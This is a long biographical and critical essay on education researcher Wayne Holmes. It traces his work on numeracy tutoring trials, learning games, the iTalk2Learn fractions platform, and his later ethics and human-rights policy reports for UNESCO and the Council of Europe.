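# Wayne Holmes: his career, publications and policy work on AI in education

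## From film teaching to an Oxford doctorate and AI tutors (to 2016)

Wayne Holmes is a British education researcher. His British Educational Research Association (BERA) profile, *Wayne Holmes, Dr*, lists him as a full professor at University College London (UCL). His field there is the critical study of AI and education, which for him means examining how AI in schools affects ethics, human rights and social justice. He came to the subject by helping to design tutoring software for children in the mid-2010s, when he also co-wrote a report urging people in education to take such software seriously.

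Holmes joined the field of artificial intelligence in education (AIED), which took shape in the 1980s, after the first few teaching systems appeared in the 1970s. Its researchers build AI tools for learning and study what happens when people use them. They draw on the learning sciences, disciplines such as psychology and education research that study how people learn and how teaching and tools can help.

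The field's best-known product is the intelligent tutoring system, software that sets step-by-step exercises and adapts its hints and next task to each pupil's answers. An early example from the 1970s, BUGGY, taught addition and subtraction by matching each wrong answer against a library of known mistakes. Luckin, Holmes and colleagues explain in *Intelligence Unleashed* (2016) that a typical later system has three models. The domain model covers the subject, such as how to add two fractions, the pedagogical model covers ways of teaching it, and the learner model records what the pupil has mastered, got wrong or lost patience with. An algorithm uses all three to choose what the pupil does next.

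In exploratory learning environments, pupils have no set questions and learn by manipulating objects on the screen and trying out ideas. Many pupils flounder when left to explore without guidance, while those using a tutoring system can finish its exercises by following a procedure they do not understand. Much of Holmes's early research concerned ways to address these two familiar problems.

### Film, teaching and a children's charity

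Holmes described his career in a talk at Beijing Normal University, *Talking, feedback, inhibition, emotions... and learning* (2017). He took a first degree in film and a master's in philosophy. He spent about eight years in each of three jobs: teaching film, photography and media studies; making educational films; and heading research for an international children's educational charity, where he developed and studied teaching programmes. He also took an MSc in education and a doctorate in education, on learning and technology, at Oxford. He did not date the degrees or the three jobs, and some of the jobs may have overlapped with his studies. His doctoral thesis dates from 2013. The Org's unsourced directory entry, *Wayne Holmes*, lists the film degree as from the University of Westminster and the philosophy degree as from Greenwich.

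Holmes did not name the charity. The obvious candidate is Catch Up, a British not-for-profit that trains school staff to help struggling pupils, because he co-wrote evaluations of its numeracy and reading programmes, the second in *Early intervention to prevent long-term literacy difficulties*. But the University of Oxford's project page for *Catch Up Numeracy* places him in the university's Department of Education and lists the charity's own people separately, so the identification is plausible but unconfirmed.

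### Catch Up Numeracy and its trials

Catch Up Numeracy is for primary pupils who have fallen behind in arithmetic. A teaching assistant works with one child at a time, for two 15-minute sessions a week. The Oxford psychologist Ann Dowker and the programme's other developers based it on research showing that numeracy consists of fairly separate skills, so a child may be good at one and struggle with another. The assistant therefore tests the child on ten components, including counting aloud, estimation and word problems, and spends the sessions on the weak ones.

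Holmes and Dowker reported on the programme in *Catch Up Numeracy* (2013), using data for 440 children. On average, children who received it gained more than twice as much as typical pupils would be expected to, and more than twice as much as children whose maths support did not target their weak points. The researchers concluded that targeted help need not be intensive or given by a highly trained teacher.

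Details on the University of Oxford page make the result look less solid. Of the 440 children, 348 received Catch Up, 50 received the same amount of untargeted one-to-one help and 42 received only ordinary lessons. Both comparisons therefore rest on small groups. The children were just under nine on average, with a "mathematics age" about ten and a half months lower. The Caxton Trust, the charity that runs Catch Up, provided part of the funding.

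*Catch Up Numeracy* (Rutt, Easton and Stacey, 2014) is an independent evaluation of a trial that ran in 54 English schools from September 2012 to July 2013. In each school, the evaluators randomly allocated six struggling pupils: two to Catch Up, two to the same amount of one-to-one time with an assistant who did not use the programme, and two to normal teaching. Compared with normal teaching, Catch Up had an effect size of +0.21 (the difference between the groups' average results, measured in standard deviations), which the evaluators translated into about three extra months of progress over the year. The equal-time group did just as well, at +0.27, or about four months.

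The choice of comparison group determines what the trial measures. A tutored child gets both the programme and half an hour a week of an adult's undivided attention, so a comparison with normal teaching measures their combined effect. When the comparison children get the same half hour of attention, the trial measures only the effect of the programme's content and method, and here the evaluators detected none.

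That does not fully explain the gap between the two studies, because Holmes and Dowker also had an equal-time group and found a large advantage over it. Random allocation is one likely reason for the gap. In an earlier trial with 246 pupils, Dowker and a colleague from Catch Up had let schools decide which child went into which group, and Rutt and colleagues warned that this could have biased the result in either direction. Rutt and colleagues' own trial could have missed a real difference, because both kinds of assistant worked in the same schools and some assistants in the equal-time group had picked up Catch Up's methods.

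A larger trial removed most of that doubt. Hodgen, Adkins and Ainsworth (2022), in *Can teaching assistants improve attainment and attitudes of low performing pupils*, studied 1,794 low-attaining pupils aged 7 to 10, with 300 assistants in 150 schools. The comparison schools gave pupils the same amount of support time and had access to published guidance on using assistants well, but not to Catch Up training or materials. After a full school year, the Catch Up pupils showed no gain in attainment over the others, though there was some evidence of better attitudes to the subject. The trial had no untutored group, so the earlier trial remains the better evidence that the tutoring itself helps.

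Holmes later warned in *Digital games-based learning* (2018) that researchers or developers who evaluate their own product tend to overestimate its effectiveness, a distortion known as super-realisation bias. The history of Catch Up Numeracy fits that description rather well.

### Learning games: zondle and "Level up!"

By then Holmes had been working on games for some years. In a small 2011 study, he followed six children whose parents used school reading games with them at home. He also describes himself as a co-founder of zondle, a web platform for learning games. EdSurge's *zondle* (2012) dates its launch to January 2011 and names Ben Barton as founder, while the contributor note in a paper by Howard-Jones, Holmes and Demetriou lists Holmes as zondle's Head of Education. Both descriptions of Holmes could be true, but they suggest that his role was mainly educational.

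Teachers typed in their own questions, and pupils answered them in any of about 40 simple games. Unusually, rewards depended partly on chance. Gorham, Mehring and Gorham, who used zondle with students in Japan, report that a correct answer gave the pupil only about a 50% chance of playing a short round of the game. In the whole-class version, Team Play, a wheel of fortune either doubled or cancelled a team's points for a right answer. The idea came from the work of Paul Howard-Jones, a neuroscientist of education at Bristol, and others. In that work, uncertain rewards produce a stronger response in the brain's dopamine system than certain ones, and a stronger response goes with better recall.

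All 56 pupils whom Gorham and colleagues surveyed at a Tokyo junior high school enjoyed zondle and wanted to use it again, but a survey of enjoyment cannot show whether they learned more. Holmes put the number of users at two million. The platform launched with a promise to stay free, but from July 2015 it charged US$8 a month.

His doctoral thesis, *Level up!*, focused on the children Catch Up had aimed to help. As many as a fifth of British primary pupils are more than two years behind their peers in maths, and existing programmes, though effective, do not help all of them enough. Holmes asked whether a digital game built on the principles of a successful numeracy programme could help. He used design-based research, in which the researcher builds a prototype, tries it in real classrooms, studies what happens and redesigns it, aiming to improve both the tool and the explanation of how it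 works.

He went through this cycle three times. He tried the first version in one school, rebuilt it after comments from teachers and children, and tried the second version in three schools. He then studied the final version online with 24 schools, continuing until new data stopped adding to the analysis.

Holmes found that such a game could be useful if teachers judged it good enough to bother with. It was of "limited use" on its own and helped most when children and staff talked about it, with much of the teaching happening through that talk. Holmes had no comparison group, so the thesis offers evidence about how people used the game but very little about how much maths they learned from it. Like the Catch Up trials, though, it suggests that the adult working alongside the child is important.

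### iTalk2Learn

From 2014 to 2016 Holmes was both a senior teaching associate at the University of Bristol's Graduate School of Education and a researcher at the UCL Knowledge Lab, a centre that studies technology in learning. His projects included unLocke, a classroom game meant to train children to suppress a quick wrong answer (for instance, that −5 is larger than −1) and think again.

His main AI project was iTalk2Learn, a three-year collaboration between four universities and three companies, funded by the European Union. His colleagues included Manolis Mavrikis of the Knowledge Lab, a specialist in intelligent support for pupils as they explore. The team wanted to teach fractions by combining two kinds of software that AIED researchers usually build separately. A tutoring system would give practice in procedures, such as adding two fractions. An exploratory environment would build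 conceptual knowledge, meaning an understanding of what a fraction is and why the procedure works.

A session began in the exploratory part, Fractions Lab. A child might have to make a fraction equal to 3/4 with 12 as its denominator, using number lines, rectangles or measures of liquid. If the child put the 12 on top, the first message was "Have you changed the numerator or denominator?" If the mistake came up again, the child got a reminder that the denominator is the bottom part, then a suggestion to check it and, as a last resort, an instruction that gave the number.

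Then the software had to decide what the child should do next:

1. It rated the child as under-challenged, over-challenged or about right. The main clue was how many help messages the child had needed. In the speech version it also used the sound of the child's voice, such as the length of the vowels.
2. A child who was struggling got an easier exploratory task on the same idea.
3. A child at about the right level moved to the tutoring system, for practice on the point just explored.
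4. After five practice tasks, or sooner if they had become too easy, the child went back to Fractions Lab.

The software also estimated the child's mood using a Bayesian network, a model that revises probabilities as evidence comes in. The evidence was key words from the child's speech and the child's response to earlier advice. The estimate helped the software choose between praise and a prompt to think aloud, and between a discreet light bulb and a pop-up window that the child had to close before going on.

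Holmes described an experiment with three groups. One used the full platform with speech, another used it without speech, and the third had speech and practice exercises but no exploratory tasks. In the UK, 184 pupils aged 8 to 10 from three schools took part and 177 finished. In Germany, 243 pupils aged 10 to 12 from five schools took part, but the results of one class of 33 were lost to a technical failure, leaving usable data for 210. Every group used the software for about 40 minutes and took a short fractions test before and after.

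To find out whether the combination worked, the team compared the full platform with the practice-only version. In the UK, 61 pupils used the full platform and 60 used the practice-only version. In Germany, the numbers were 100 and 51. The table gives each group's change between the two tests in standard deviations, with 95% confidence intervals, as Holmes presented them.

| Country and condition | Conceptual knowledge | Procedural knowledge |
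|---|---|---|
| UK, full platform | 0.58 (0.22 to 0.94) | 0.65 (0.28 to 1.01) |
| UK, practice only | −0.21 (−0.57 to 0.15) | 0.38 (0.02 to 0.74) |
| Germany, full platform | 0.59 (0.30 to 0.87) | 0.54 (0.26 to 0.82) |
| Germany, practice only | −0.32 (−0.71 to 0.07) | 0.28 (−0.11 to 0.67) |

In both countries the full platform produced significantly larger gains in conceptual knowledge. For procedural knowledge the team's published analysis found no significant difference between the groups. That is a respectable result for the combination, because its users had spent only about half their time on practice exercises and had not visibly fallen behind. (These figures are not comparable with the +0.21 for Catch Up. They track one group over time, while a trial's effect size measures the distance between two groups.)

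The main weakness was the test, which had three conceptual and three procedural questions. In Germany, the internal consistency of the conceptual questions, which approaches 1 when questions measure the same thing, was slightly below zero. It is hard to know what a gain on such a scale means, although the same pattern did appear in the UK, where the questions were somewhat more consistent. The team also had no group that used only the exploratory tasks, so the benefit may have come from Fractions Lab alone rather than from the mixture. Everything took place in a single session of about 90 minutes, so it is unclear whether any gains lasted.

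The results were weaker for speech, the feature that gave the project its name. In the UK, pupils gained 0.75 standard deviations with it and 0.44 without. In Germany, the figures were 0.75 and 0.69. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the two German groups had started far apart, with average scores of 1.74 and 2.86 out of 6. Holmes reported the lack of significance but still told his audience that speech "did appear to contribute" to learning and engagement. The UK figures are consistent with that claim, but the German figures give it almost no support.

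### "Intelligence Unleashed"

While iTalk2Learn was producing these mixed results, Holmes helped make the case for AIED to a much wider public in *Intelligence Unleashed*. He wrote it with Rose Luckin, a professor at the UCL Knowledge Lab who had worked in the field for over 20 years, and Mark Griffiths and Laurie Forcier of the education company Pearson. Luckin told the newspaper Schools Week that it was the only report on the subject for a non-academic audience (Luckin, 2016, *Rose Luckin*). She wanted educators to start discussing what they wanted from AI before companies imposed it on them.

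Luckin and colleagues wrote out of "impatience with the status quo". They complained that after nearly three decades of research AIED was still a cottage industry, and that many of its best ideas never left the laboratory. If that changed, they argued, every learner could have a personal tutor. Software could put together well-matched groups for joint work and alert the teacher when a discussion went off track. Continuous analysis of pupils' work would replace "stop-and-test" exams, and a learning companion stored in the cloud could accompany a person through school and beyond. They also expected AI tutors to help narrow the gap between rich and poor pupils as the price of the systems fell. Teachers would remain but have less marking and record-keeping to do.

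The case for the personal tutor began from the value of one-to-one human teaching, which no school system can afford for everyone. The first Catch Up trial supports the value of such teaching, but not the step to software that tutors "without an individual teacher having to be present", since regular time with a person seems to have been what helped those children. Luckin said there was a good body of evidence that adaptive tutoring software was effective. iTalk2Learn could add only a little to that evidence, and the report cites the project only as an example of how much a learner model can contain.

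Pearson funded and published the report and employed two of its four authors. The company sells courseware and assessment, which, according to the report, AI would transform. A notice in the report states that the opinions are the authors' alone, and nothing suggests that Pearson dictated them, but the company could still have influenced the report less directly. Michael Barber, who led the Pearson office where Griffiths and Forcier worked, wrote the foreword, and the argument against conventional exams draws on earlier publications by Barber and two other Pearson employees.

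Luckin and colleagues gave ethics one page. They asked who owns the data that pupils generate, who may use it and who is responsible for mistakes. They worried that a lifelong AI companion might keep a permanent record of a child's failures, and that an AI teaching assistant might become a "classroom spy" on the teacher. They left these questions open and moved on to augmented reality and wearable sensors. In Beijing a year later, Holmes's research aims still included lifelong AI companions and assessment without exams. He also gave a short list of concerns about developers who saw "no need" for teachers.

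## The Open University and Nesta: a turn to ethics (2016-2020)

In 2016 Holmes became a lecturer at the Institute of Educational Technology of the Open University (OU), Britain's distance-teaching university. Most of the OU projects he listed in his April 2017 talk in Beijing had little to do with schoolchildren. One looked for ways to compare online universities. Another, with money from Beijing Normal University, used OU data to relate the design of courses to students' results. Two others concerned how the OU developed its modules and how it could do better in the National Student Survey. The fifth was TeSLA, an EU-funded project on software that checks whether the person taking an online assessment is really the student. Such checks are useful to a distance university, but they require it to collect identifying data on the people it tests.

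### Complaints about developers

In Beijing, Holmes divided his research into two tracks. The first was to build the AI companions, teaching assistants and exam-free assessment that *Intelligence Unleashed* had promised. The second was to use data mining to study learning itself, for instance to find misconceptions that teachers had missed.

Holmes worried about the people building the tools, in universities as well as companies. Some saw no need for teachers. Others thought they knew enough about learning, perhaps because they had been to school, and ignored more than a century of research. They accepted fashionable ideas such as "learning styles", the discredited theory that each person learns best in one particular mode. Holmes expected AIED to go ahead with or without the learning scientists. In the spring of 2017 he was criticising his field for bad teaching, and ethics was not yet his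 subject. He did not list privacy, bias or surveillance among his worries, although he had just described TeSLA.

Holmes made the same complaint at length in his 2018 chapter on digital games. In seven of the ten years up to 2014, the Horizon Report, a forecast of educational technology, had predicted that schools would adopt learning games "within two to three years". The 2015 report left games out, and they were still uncommon in classrooms. Holmes gave practical reasons, such as the cost of equipment and the time teachers need to learn each game. But he concentrated on developers who cared about gameplay and assumed that a motivated player must be learning. Many of them looked down on drill games, although pupils who never practise soon forget what they have worked out.

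He was equally critical of the evidence, arguing that too many evaluations were poorly designed experiments that made little allowance for novelty, which can make any new game look effective for a while. Holmes wanted evaluators to ask why a game worked in one classroom and not in another. He was less critical of his own idea that developers should use uncertain rewards, the principle behind zondle. He claimed a "clear link" between chance, motivation and deeper learning, although he had warned earlier in the chapter that motivation does not guarantee learning.

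Evidence on personalised learning was similarly lacking. *Technology-enhanced Personalised Learning* (2018), which Holmes and others wrote for the German foundation Robert Bosch Stiftung, says the technology has "great potential" but notes that hardly anyone had tested it in practice, even in the United States.

### "Ethics in AIED: Who Cares?"

Holmes led an OU research group called openAIED, which ran a workshop called "Ethics in AIED: Who Cares?" at the 2018 international AIED conference. Researchers from around the world discussed biased models of students, algorithms that nobody could inspect and software that recommends university courses. A second workshop followed in Chicago in June 2019. The Open University's *ETHICS in AIED* (2019) announced two speakers, Beverly Woolf, a leading American researcher on tutoring systems, and Rose Luckin, Holmes's former co-author. Holmes and four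 OU colleagues, including the professors Mike Sharples and Eileen Scanlon, organised the third workshop that September at a European conference on learning technology in Delft.

Holmes, Iniesto and colleagues set out the questions for Delft in *ETHICS in AIED* (2019). They asked who owns the records of a pupil's mistakes and emotions, how pupils or schools can opt out of a large dataset or challenge the way it represents them, and what companies owe to the people who use their products. They also asked whether it is ethical to build software on instructionism, in which the system delivers content for the pupil to absorb, when many learning scientists dispute that approach. Covadonga Rodrigo, from Spain's distance university UNED, spoke about sexist robots, and a Dutch team presented a study of how well people understand what they consent to when they hand over personal data. The organisers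 hoped to draw up ethics policies for the International AIED Society. They also wanted participants to weigh the harm that failing to innovate could do.

Holmes summed up his case in the phrase "moral vacuum". In an undated article for the OU's news site, *Ethics in Artificial Intelligence in education*, he wrote that there was "virtually no research" on the ethics of AI in education, and no guidelines, policies or regulations for it. By 2019 he had softened this to "little research" and saw "encouraging signs".

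Holmes was wrong that no guidelines existed. Aiken and Epstein had published ten principles in the field's journal in 2000, including one that systems should not attempt to replace the teacher. Holmes later acknowledged these principles and added that AIED researchers had not widely adopted them. Writing another set would not obviously solve that problem.

Holmes also named several possible harms in the OU article. Data about a student might be inaccurate or outside the student's control. Algorithms might be biased, and people cannot easily inspect how a deep neural network, a program that learns patterns from large amounts of data, reaches a decision. There might also be problems that nobody had yet identified. His one concrete example was a hypothetical question about what happens if biased algorithms give a student wrong and unfair assessments. While he raised these concerns, Holmes was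 also helping the OU adopt AI as academic lead of its AI working group. The university was investigating chatbots to support students around the clock.

### "Artificial Intelligence in Education" (2019)

Holmes still saw potential for AI in schools. *Artificial Intelligence in Education* (Holmes, Bialik and Fadel, 2019) called the possibilities "profound" and, for the time being, "overhyped". It was published by the Center for Curriculum Redesign, the Boston organisation that Charles Fadel had founded and where Maya Bialik was research manager. The first half covers what children should learn when a machine can look up almost anything. The book recommends concentrating on core concepts that pupils can apply to new problems. The second half covers how AI might help to teach them.

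They declined to define AIED and described its range instead. They left out tools for administrators, such as timetabling software, and covered those for students and teachers. Holmes listed the main student tools a year later in Nesta's *The right kind of AI in education*:

- tutoring systems, some of which teach through dialogue
- exploratory learning environments
- virtual agents
- automated evaluation of writing
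- "learning network orchestrators", which connect students with one another or with tutors.

Few tools for teachers existed. The book also uses SAMR, a four-step scale for educational technology. At the first step, a new tool substitutes for an old one and changes nothing else. At the second it augments the old one, at the third it modifies the task, and at the fourth it makes possible a task that nobody could have set before. The three expected AI to have its greatest effect at the fourth step.

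Their history of teaching machines gives some grounds for caution. In the 1920s the American psychologist Sidney Pressey argued that a machine for marking multiple-choice tests would free teachers for more inspiring work. Holmes had helped make nearly the same promise some ninety years later in *Intelligence Unleashed*.

The chapter on tutoring systems opens with Benjamin Bloom's 1984 claim that one-to-one tutoring lifts the average student two standard deviations above students taught in a class. If that were right, an automatic tutor of the same quality would be very valuable. A footnote gives the psychologist Kurt VanLehn's later estimate for human tutors, 0.79, which is still large but less than half as much. Another footnote quotes the Horizon Report's forecast that adaptive learning and AI were "two to three years" from adoption. Holmes had just written a chapter about how badly that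 forecast had turned out for games.

The hopes expressed in the Beijing talk also appear in the book. Tom Vander Ark, a former head of education at the Gates Foundation, reviewed it in Getting Smart's *The Promise and Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Education* (2019). He highlighted learning companions, AI teaching assistants and continuous assessment that would end standardised tests and give each student an accredited record of everything learned. He also noted warnings about privacy and about tutoring systems that reduce students' control over their learning. TeachOnline.ca's *Artificial Intelligence In Education* expressed more alarm, calling the book "at times disturbing" and stressing the risk that products would develop faster than schools' ability to manage them.

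### Nesta and the "right kind" of AI

By July 2019 Holmes had a sharper objection to tutoring software, which he explained to Junaid Mubeen of Whizz Education, a company he had worked with on iTalk2Learn (Whizz Education, *The unintended consequences of AI in Education*, 2019). He said the software gives each pupil a personal route, but every route leads to the same place, usually an exam. He took an Uber to go where the bus did not, he said, and if the destination was the same he might as well take the bus. He added that developers whose product is judged on test scores will design it to raise them and neglect everything else. He preferred Smart Learning Partner, a Beijing service that lets students choose a human tutor rated by other students.

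The comparison with the bus is less convincing for something like fractions. Every child needs to learn them, so a better route is worth having, and iTalk2Learn had tried to provide one. In the interview, Holmes also accepted that digital content would help children in classes of 150 or with no teacher, but said "we lose too much by removing the human interaction". His objection is a good argument against replacing teachers, but it hardly applies where there are none.

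Holmes was still at the OU in September 2019. By about February 2020 he was writing as principal researcher for education at Nesta, a British innovation foundation. Nesta had earlier funded a report he worked on about collaborative problem solving. It says he led the development of its education research agenda but gives no dates for the post. By April 2021 he was publishing from UCL.

The title of his Nesta post came from the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, who argue that the drive to automate may crowd out a "right" kind of AI with better social results. Holmes criticised tutoring systems for a "spoon-fed" style of teaching that keeps pupils away from teachers and classmates. There was little evidence on whether AI tools worked, and Nesta and the Department for Education had begun a programme to test them. Holmes cared more about whether the tools were doing the right job.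 He quoted a warning from Nesta's earlier report *Educ-AI-tion rebooted?* that predictions about students could lock them into undesirable paths in education and work.

His example of a promising use was FramerSpace, a platform from a UNESCO research institute where students around the world discuss issues such as migration and climate change. The software translates their posts, picks out common themes and monitors the posts for emotions. The workshops had treated records of students' emotions as an ethical problem, but Holmes did not mention this problem here.

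During these years he also advised policymakers, including Portugal's education ministry and UNESCO. He belonged to the education taskforce of the All-Party Parliamentary Group on AI, a group of British MPs and peers with no official status in Parliament. In September 2019 he described himself as a member of the taskforce, but his Nesta profile lists him as its leader. The parliamentary group later took evidence on how to design fair AI-based assessment, the subject of Big Innovation Centre's *AI in Education* (2020). It is unclear whether Holmes was involved.

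### A survey of the field's leaders

Few people attended the ethics workshops, and Holmes took this as a sign that most AIED researchers were not very interested in the subject. For *Ethics of AI in Education* (2021), Holmes, Porayska-Pomsta and colleagues then invited 60 researchers to respond to questions about it. They chose most of them for their citations or reputation, and included some younger researchers who were already known for their work. Seventeen replied, after up to three reminders.

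The form's ten open questions included whether the field pays enough attention to ethics, which issues it neglects, what sets AI in education apart from other uses of AI, and whether the field's journal should require an ethics statement with every article.

Seventeen replies can show what concerns some prominent researchers had, but not how common those concerns were. People who care about ethics are more likely to fill in a long form about it, and all 17 let the team print their names, which would make it awkward to admit indifference. Fifteen of them worked in the United States, Britain, Australia or Spain. Sharples and Scanlon had organised the Delft workshop with Holmes, and seven of the paper's eleven authors were respondents themselves. Some questions were also leading. In the first, people had to agree or disagree that AIED researchers "do not pay sufficient attention" to ethics.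 Holmes and colleagues concluded that the answers showed more interest than the poor turnout had suggested. The survey cannot support that conclusion, because the 43 people who did not reply may well be the uninterested ones.

Only one respondent flatly rejected the charge of neglect, while four accepted it only in part or took no clear position. Ken Koedinger, of Carnegie Mellon University, wrote that many people join the field to improve education for those who most need it, and that pursuing this goal is "doing ethics". But Ben du Boulay of Sussex pointed out that AIED systems need no ethical approval before schools use them in normal teaching.

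Respondents also differed about how much harm is at stake. Olga Santos of UNED thought that bad teaching by software might waste a student's time and effort, whereas a bad decision by a driverless car can kill. Her colleague Jesus Boticario wrote that AIED researchers were "constantly changing the trajectories of others' lives". Vincent Aleven, also of Carnegie Mellon, pointed out that if well-prepared and badly prepared students get the same lesson, their results will differ and the gap between them may grow. He asked whether the lesson is then unethical.

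Fourteen of the 16 who answered the question about ethics statements favoured them. But many of the 14 shared the dissenters' doubt that anyone had defined ethical AIED well enough for such a statement to mean much.

One result does support Holmes's older complaint. In one question, respondents read that the field often ignores the ethics of education and were asked to name the most important issues of that kind. Most still wrote about consent, transparency, control of data and bias, and only a few mentioned the choice of teaching method. Aleven offered a possible reason: "very few of us are trained in ethics!"

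Holmes and colleagues ended with a "strawman" framework, a rough draft for others to criticise. They drew three overlapping circles for the ethics of data, of computational methods and of education. Researchers had already worked on the ethics of data in AI and in education, but much less on the ethics of algorithms in education. Holmes and colleagues put a question mark where all three circles overlap, for problems that nobody had yet identified, including how using AI affects a person's thinking. They also suggested that AIED products could carry labels, like the allergy warnings on food, stating their known limits and likely benefits.

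The framework maps topics but gives no method for settling conflicts between them. Aleven's widening gap belongs where algorithms and education overlap, but knowing that does not help a developer decide whether to release the software.

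## UCL and the first reports for UNESCO and the Council of Europe (2020-2022)

Holmes probably returned to UCL in December 2020. The Org lists that date as the start of his professorship, a title he received later. He was still an associate professor of learning sciences and innovation in November 2022, and EUNIS, a European association for university computing, listed him at the same rank in 2023.

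He also became a researcher for the International Research Centre on Artificial Intelligence, which works under UNESCO's auspices at the Jožef Stefan Institute in Slovenia. The directory The Org lists him as an associate professor there, but this entry probably merges two posts. BERA lists him as a senior researcher at the centre and an adjunct associate professor at the University of Nova Gorica, also in Slovenia.

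At UCL, Holmes worked with Kaśka Porayska-Pomsta, a professor of AI in education and his co-author on the survey of the field's leaders. Together they edited *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Education* (2022). In his policy work, Holmes drew on the book to argue that people play a critical part at every stage of an AI system's development. People choose a system's aims and data, even if it appears to act by itself. On that view, the people who designed a tool and the people who bought it are responsible for how it affects a school's pupils.

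### UNESCO's guidance for policy-makers

Holmes was already advising UNESCO while he was at the Open University. A biography from those years says he also advised UNESCO's UK national commission, which may be how the connection began. In 2019 UNESCO and the Chinese government held a conference in Beijing that adopted the Beijing Consensus, a set of recommendations on AI and education, including one that UNESCO write guidelines for education ministries. The biography credits Holmes with leading UNESCO's policy guidelines that year.

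The guidance, *AI and education* (Miao, Holmes and colleagues, 2021), was for officials who had to decide what to do about a fast-growing market. Its principal authors were Holmes and Fengchun Miao, who ran UNESCO's unit for technology and AI in education. The other two authors, Ronghuai Huang and Hui Zhang, worked at Beijing Normal University, where Holmes had lectured in 2017. The Weidong Group of China funded the work.

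They describe AI tools for administrators, pupils and teachers. Administrators used AI to draw up timetables or, as at the Open University, to predict which students might fail. Pupils were mostly given tutoring systems, and more than 60 of these were available commercially. Exploratory environments such as Fractions Lab were hardly used outside research, and developers had given teachers little beyond a dashboard.

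Miao and colleagues repeated Holmes's familiar complaint that tutoring software personalises the route but not the destination. They also made a newer one, that teachers using such software in class often sit at a desk watching the dashboard, and lose sight of the data when they get up to walk around. Researchers had responded to this problem with Lumilo, smart glasses that display each pupil's misconceptions or inattention above the child's head. Miao and colleagues admired the technology but pointed out that it solves a problem AI had created and threatens pupils' privacy. They also criticised automatic marking, which can give credit for gibberish and deprives teachers of one of their best chances to find out what pupils understand.

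They wrote that "we simply do not have sufficient evidence" on whether the tools work. Companies reported large increases in users when schools closed for COVID-19, but there was little sign that pupils had gained much from what might have been "virtual child-minding".

The same authors then proposed a lifelong AI companion, continuous assessment in place of exams, and a permanent electronic record of everything a person has learned. *Intelligence Unleashed* had promised the same things five years earlier. This time the authors acknowledged that continuous assessment is hard to imagine without surveillance, but they did not repeat the 2016 warning about a permanent record of failure when they proposed the lifelong record.

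Their recommendations follow the Beijing Consensus. Governments should:

- set a vision for the whole education system and plan across ministries
- regulate for fair and ethical use
- draw up master plans for AI in school management, teaching and assessment
- run pilots, evaluate them and build up evidence
- support local products.

Local needs should drive adoption, not the market, and officials should weigh benefits against risks before using any AI tool at scale. This advice is cautious about particular products but still encourages ministries to adopt AI. A ministry that followed it would test a tutoring system before buying it, while also writing a master plan for using AI throughout its schools.

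The guidance also contradicts itself. It quotes a 2018 statement by Holmes and others that nobody had enacted regulations on the ethics of AI in education. A page later it describes Chinese regulations from October 2019 that require parents' consent and encrypted data. These regulations had stopped schools, perhaps only temporarily, from using cameras that read pupils' expressions and headbands that record their brain activity.

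### A human-rights report for the Council of Europe

The Council of Europe is a human-rights organisation of 46 states, based in Strasbourg and separate from the European Union. In 2019 its Committee of Ministers, which represents the member governments, warned that AI could undermine independent thinking, "the very core of education". Yet the Council's committee on a legal framework for AI had left education out of its work. Holmes, Persson and colleagues wrote *Artificial Intelligence and Education* (2022) to fill this gap. The Council held a working conference in Strasbourg under the report's full title in October 2022 (Council of Europe, *Artificial Intelligence and Education*, 2023) and published the report in November.

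Jen Persson directs defend digital me, a group that campaigns in England for children's rights over their data. The other three authors, Irene-Angelica Chounta of Duisburg-Essen, Barbara Wasson of Bergen and Vania Dimitrova of Leeds, worked in educational technology and so knew the field they were criticising. Dimitrova was president of the International AIED Society.

They used the label AI&ED, for "AI and education", because AIED covers only the use of AI tools for learning. AI&ED also includes analysing data to study how people learn, and teaching about AI. This teaching has a technological side, how AI works, and a human side, how it affects people's privacy, jobs and freedom to decide. They complained that most courses taught the technological side and added a little ethics at the end.

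In an appendix, Holmes and colleagues wrote that the UNESCO guidance, which he had co-written a year earlier, "does not offer a critical view", especially of human rights. This judgment is harsh and slightly unfair, since the guidance makes most of the same criticisms of teaching methods and evidence. The main addition in 2022 was the legal argument.

### The argument, right by right

Because very little had been written on AI, education and human rights together, the five began with a general primer on AI and human rights that the Council had commissioned from the Alan Turing Institute in London. They took rights from the primer and from children's-rights law and worked out what each would mean in a school.

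Holmes and colleagues began with the right to education, because companies and governments often present AI as a way to reach children who have no qualified teacher. They accepted that AI might help some of these children now, but objected that it doesn't fix the underlying shortage of teachers. They preferred tools that help inexperienced teachers to teach better. This is a more careful answer than Holmes gave in 2019, but training enough teachers takes years, and a child without one may have left school by then. Governments can pay for both software and teacher training, so the objection is strongest when they use the software as an excuse to delay the training.

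The primer would reserve for people any task that would risk violating human dignity if a machine did it. Holmes and colleagues went further, saying that schools should not delegate teaching, assessment or any related decision to an AI system "unless it can be shown" that doing so carries no such risk. This shifts the burden of proof from critics, who would otherwise have to identify a danger, to developers, who have to rule one out. Holmes and colleagues did not explain how a developer could do that, or what would make a fractions exercise violate a child's dignity. Read literally, the rule would apply to iTalk2Learn, whose software decided what each child did next.

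To protect autonomy, the five argued that software alone should not decide a grade, a learning pathway or anything else with serious effects, and that a person should review any such decision a pupil challenges. The law already provides for challenges, but families have no consistent way to opt out of profiling and prediction. The five also derived a right to refuse AI tools in class, without any harm to the child's education, from the child's right to be heard. A school that respected this right would need another way to teach the same lesson.

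Non-discrimination involves both access and bias. Families who can afford the technology may gain a further advantage. Machine-learning tools are trained on data from past users, mainly in schools in richer countries, so they may work poorly for other children. Software that profiles behaviour might even label a child as disabled without a diagnosis from a qualified professional.

The authors also discussed transparency, which they classed as a data right rather than a human right. A teacher or parent should be able to see why a tool made a recommendation, and to overrule it. They could not find any easily available commercial product that genuinely allowed this.

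They were less consistent about economic exploitation. They argued that a child who writes a poem owns it, while a company may profit from the data the child produces by using its software. They then conceded that treating data as property is an American idea, that European law treats data protection as a fundamental right and not a commodity, and that nobody could separate a child's data from the parent's or teacher's. Yet in their closing list of needs, they called for "intellectual property rights" to stay with the learner. A ban on commercial use would fit their reasoning better.

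The chapter on democracy consists largely of questions. The main concern is that software that gives each child a separate path may weaken the classroom as a place where children learn to live and make decisions together.

### Cameras and grades

The chapter on the rule of law includes real cases. In one, the Swedish data protection authority fined a school €20,000 for trying out facial recognition to record attendance, even though the pupils had consented. The case concerned the right to privacy and the special protection that European law gives to biometric data such as faces. Consent was not a sufficient defence, because pupils depend on their school and cannot freely refuse what it asks. The school had also failed to assess the risks adequately or to consult the authority first.

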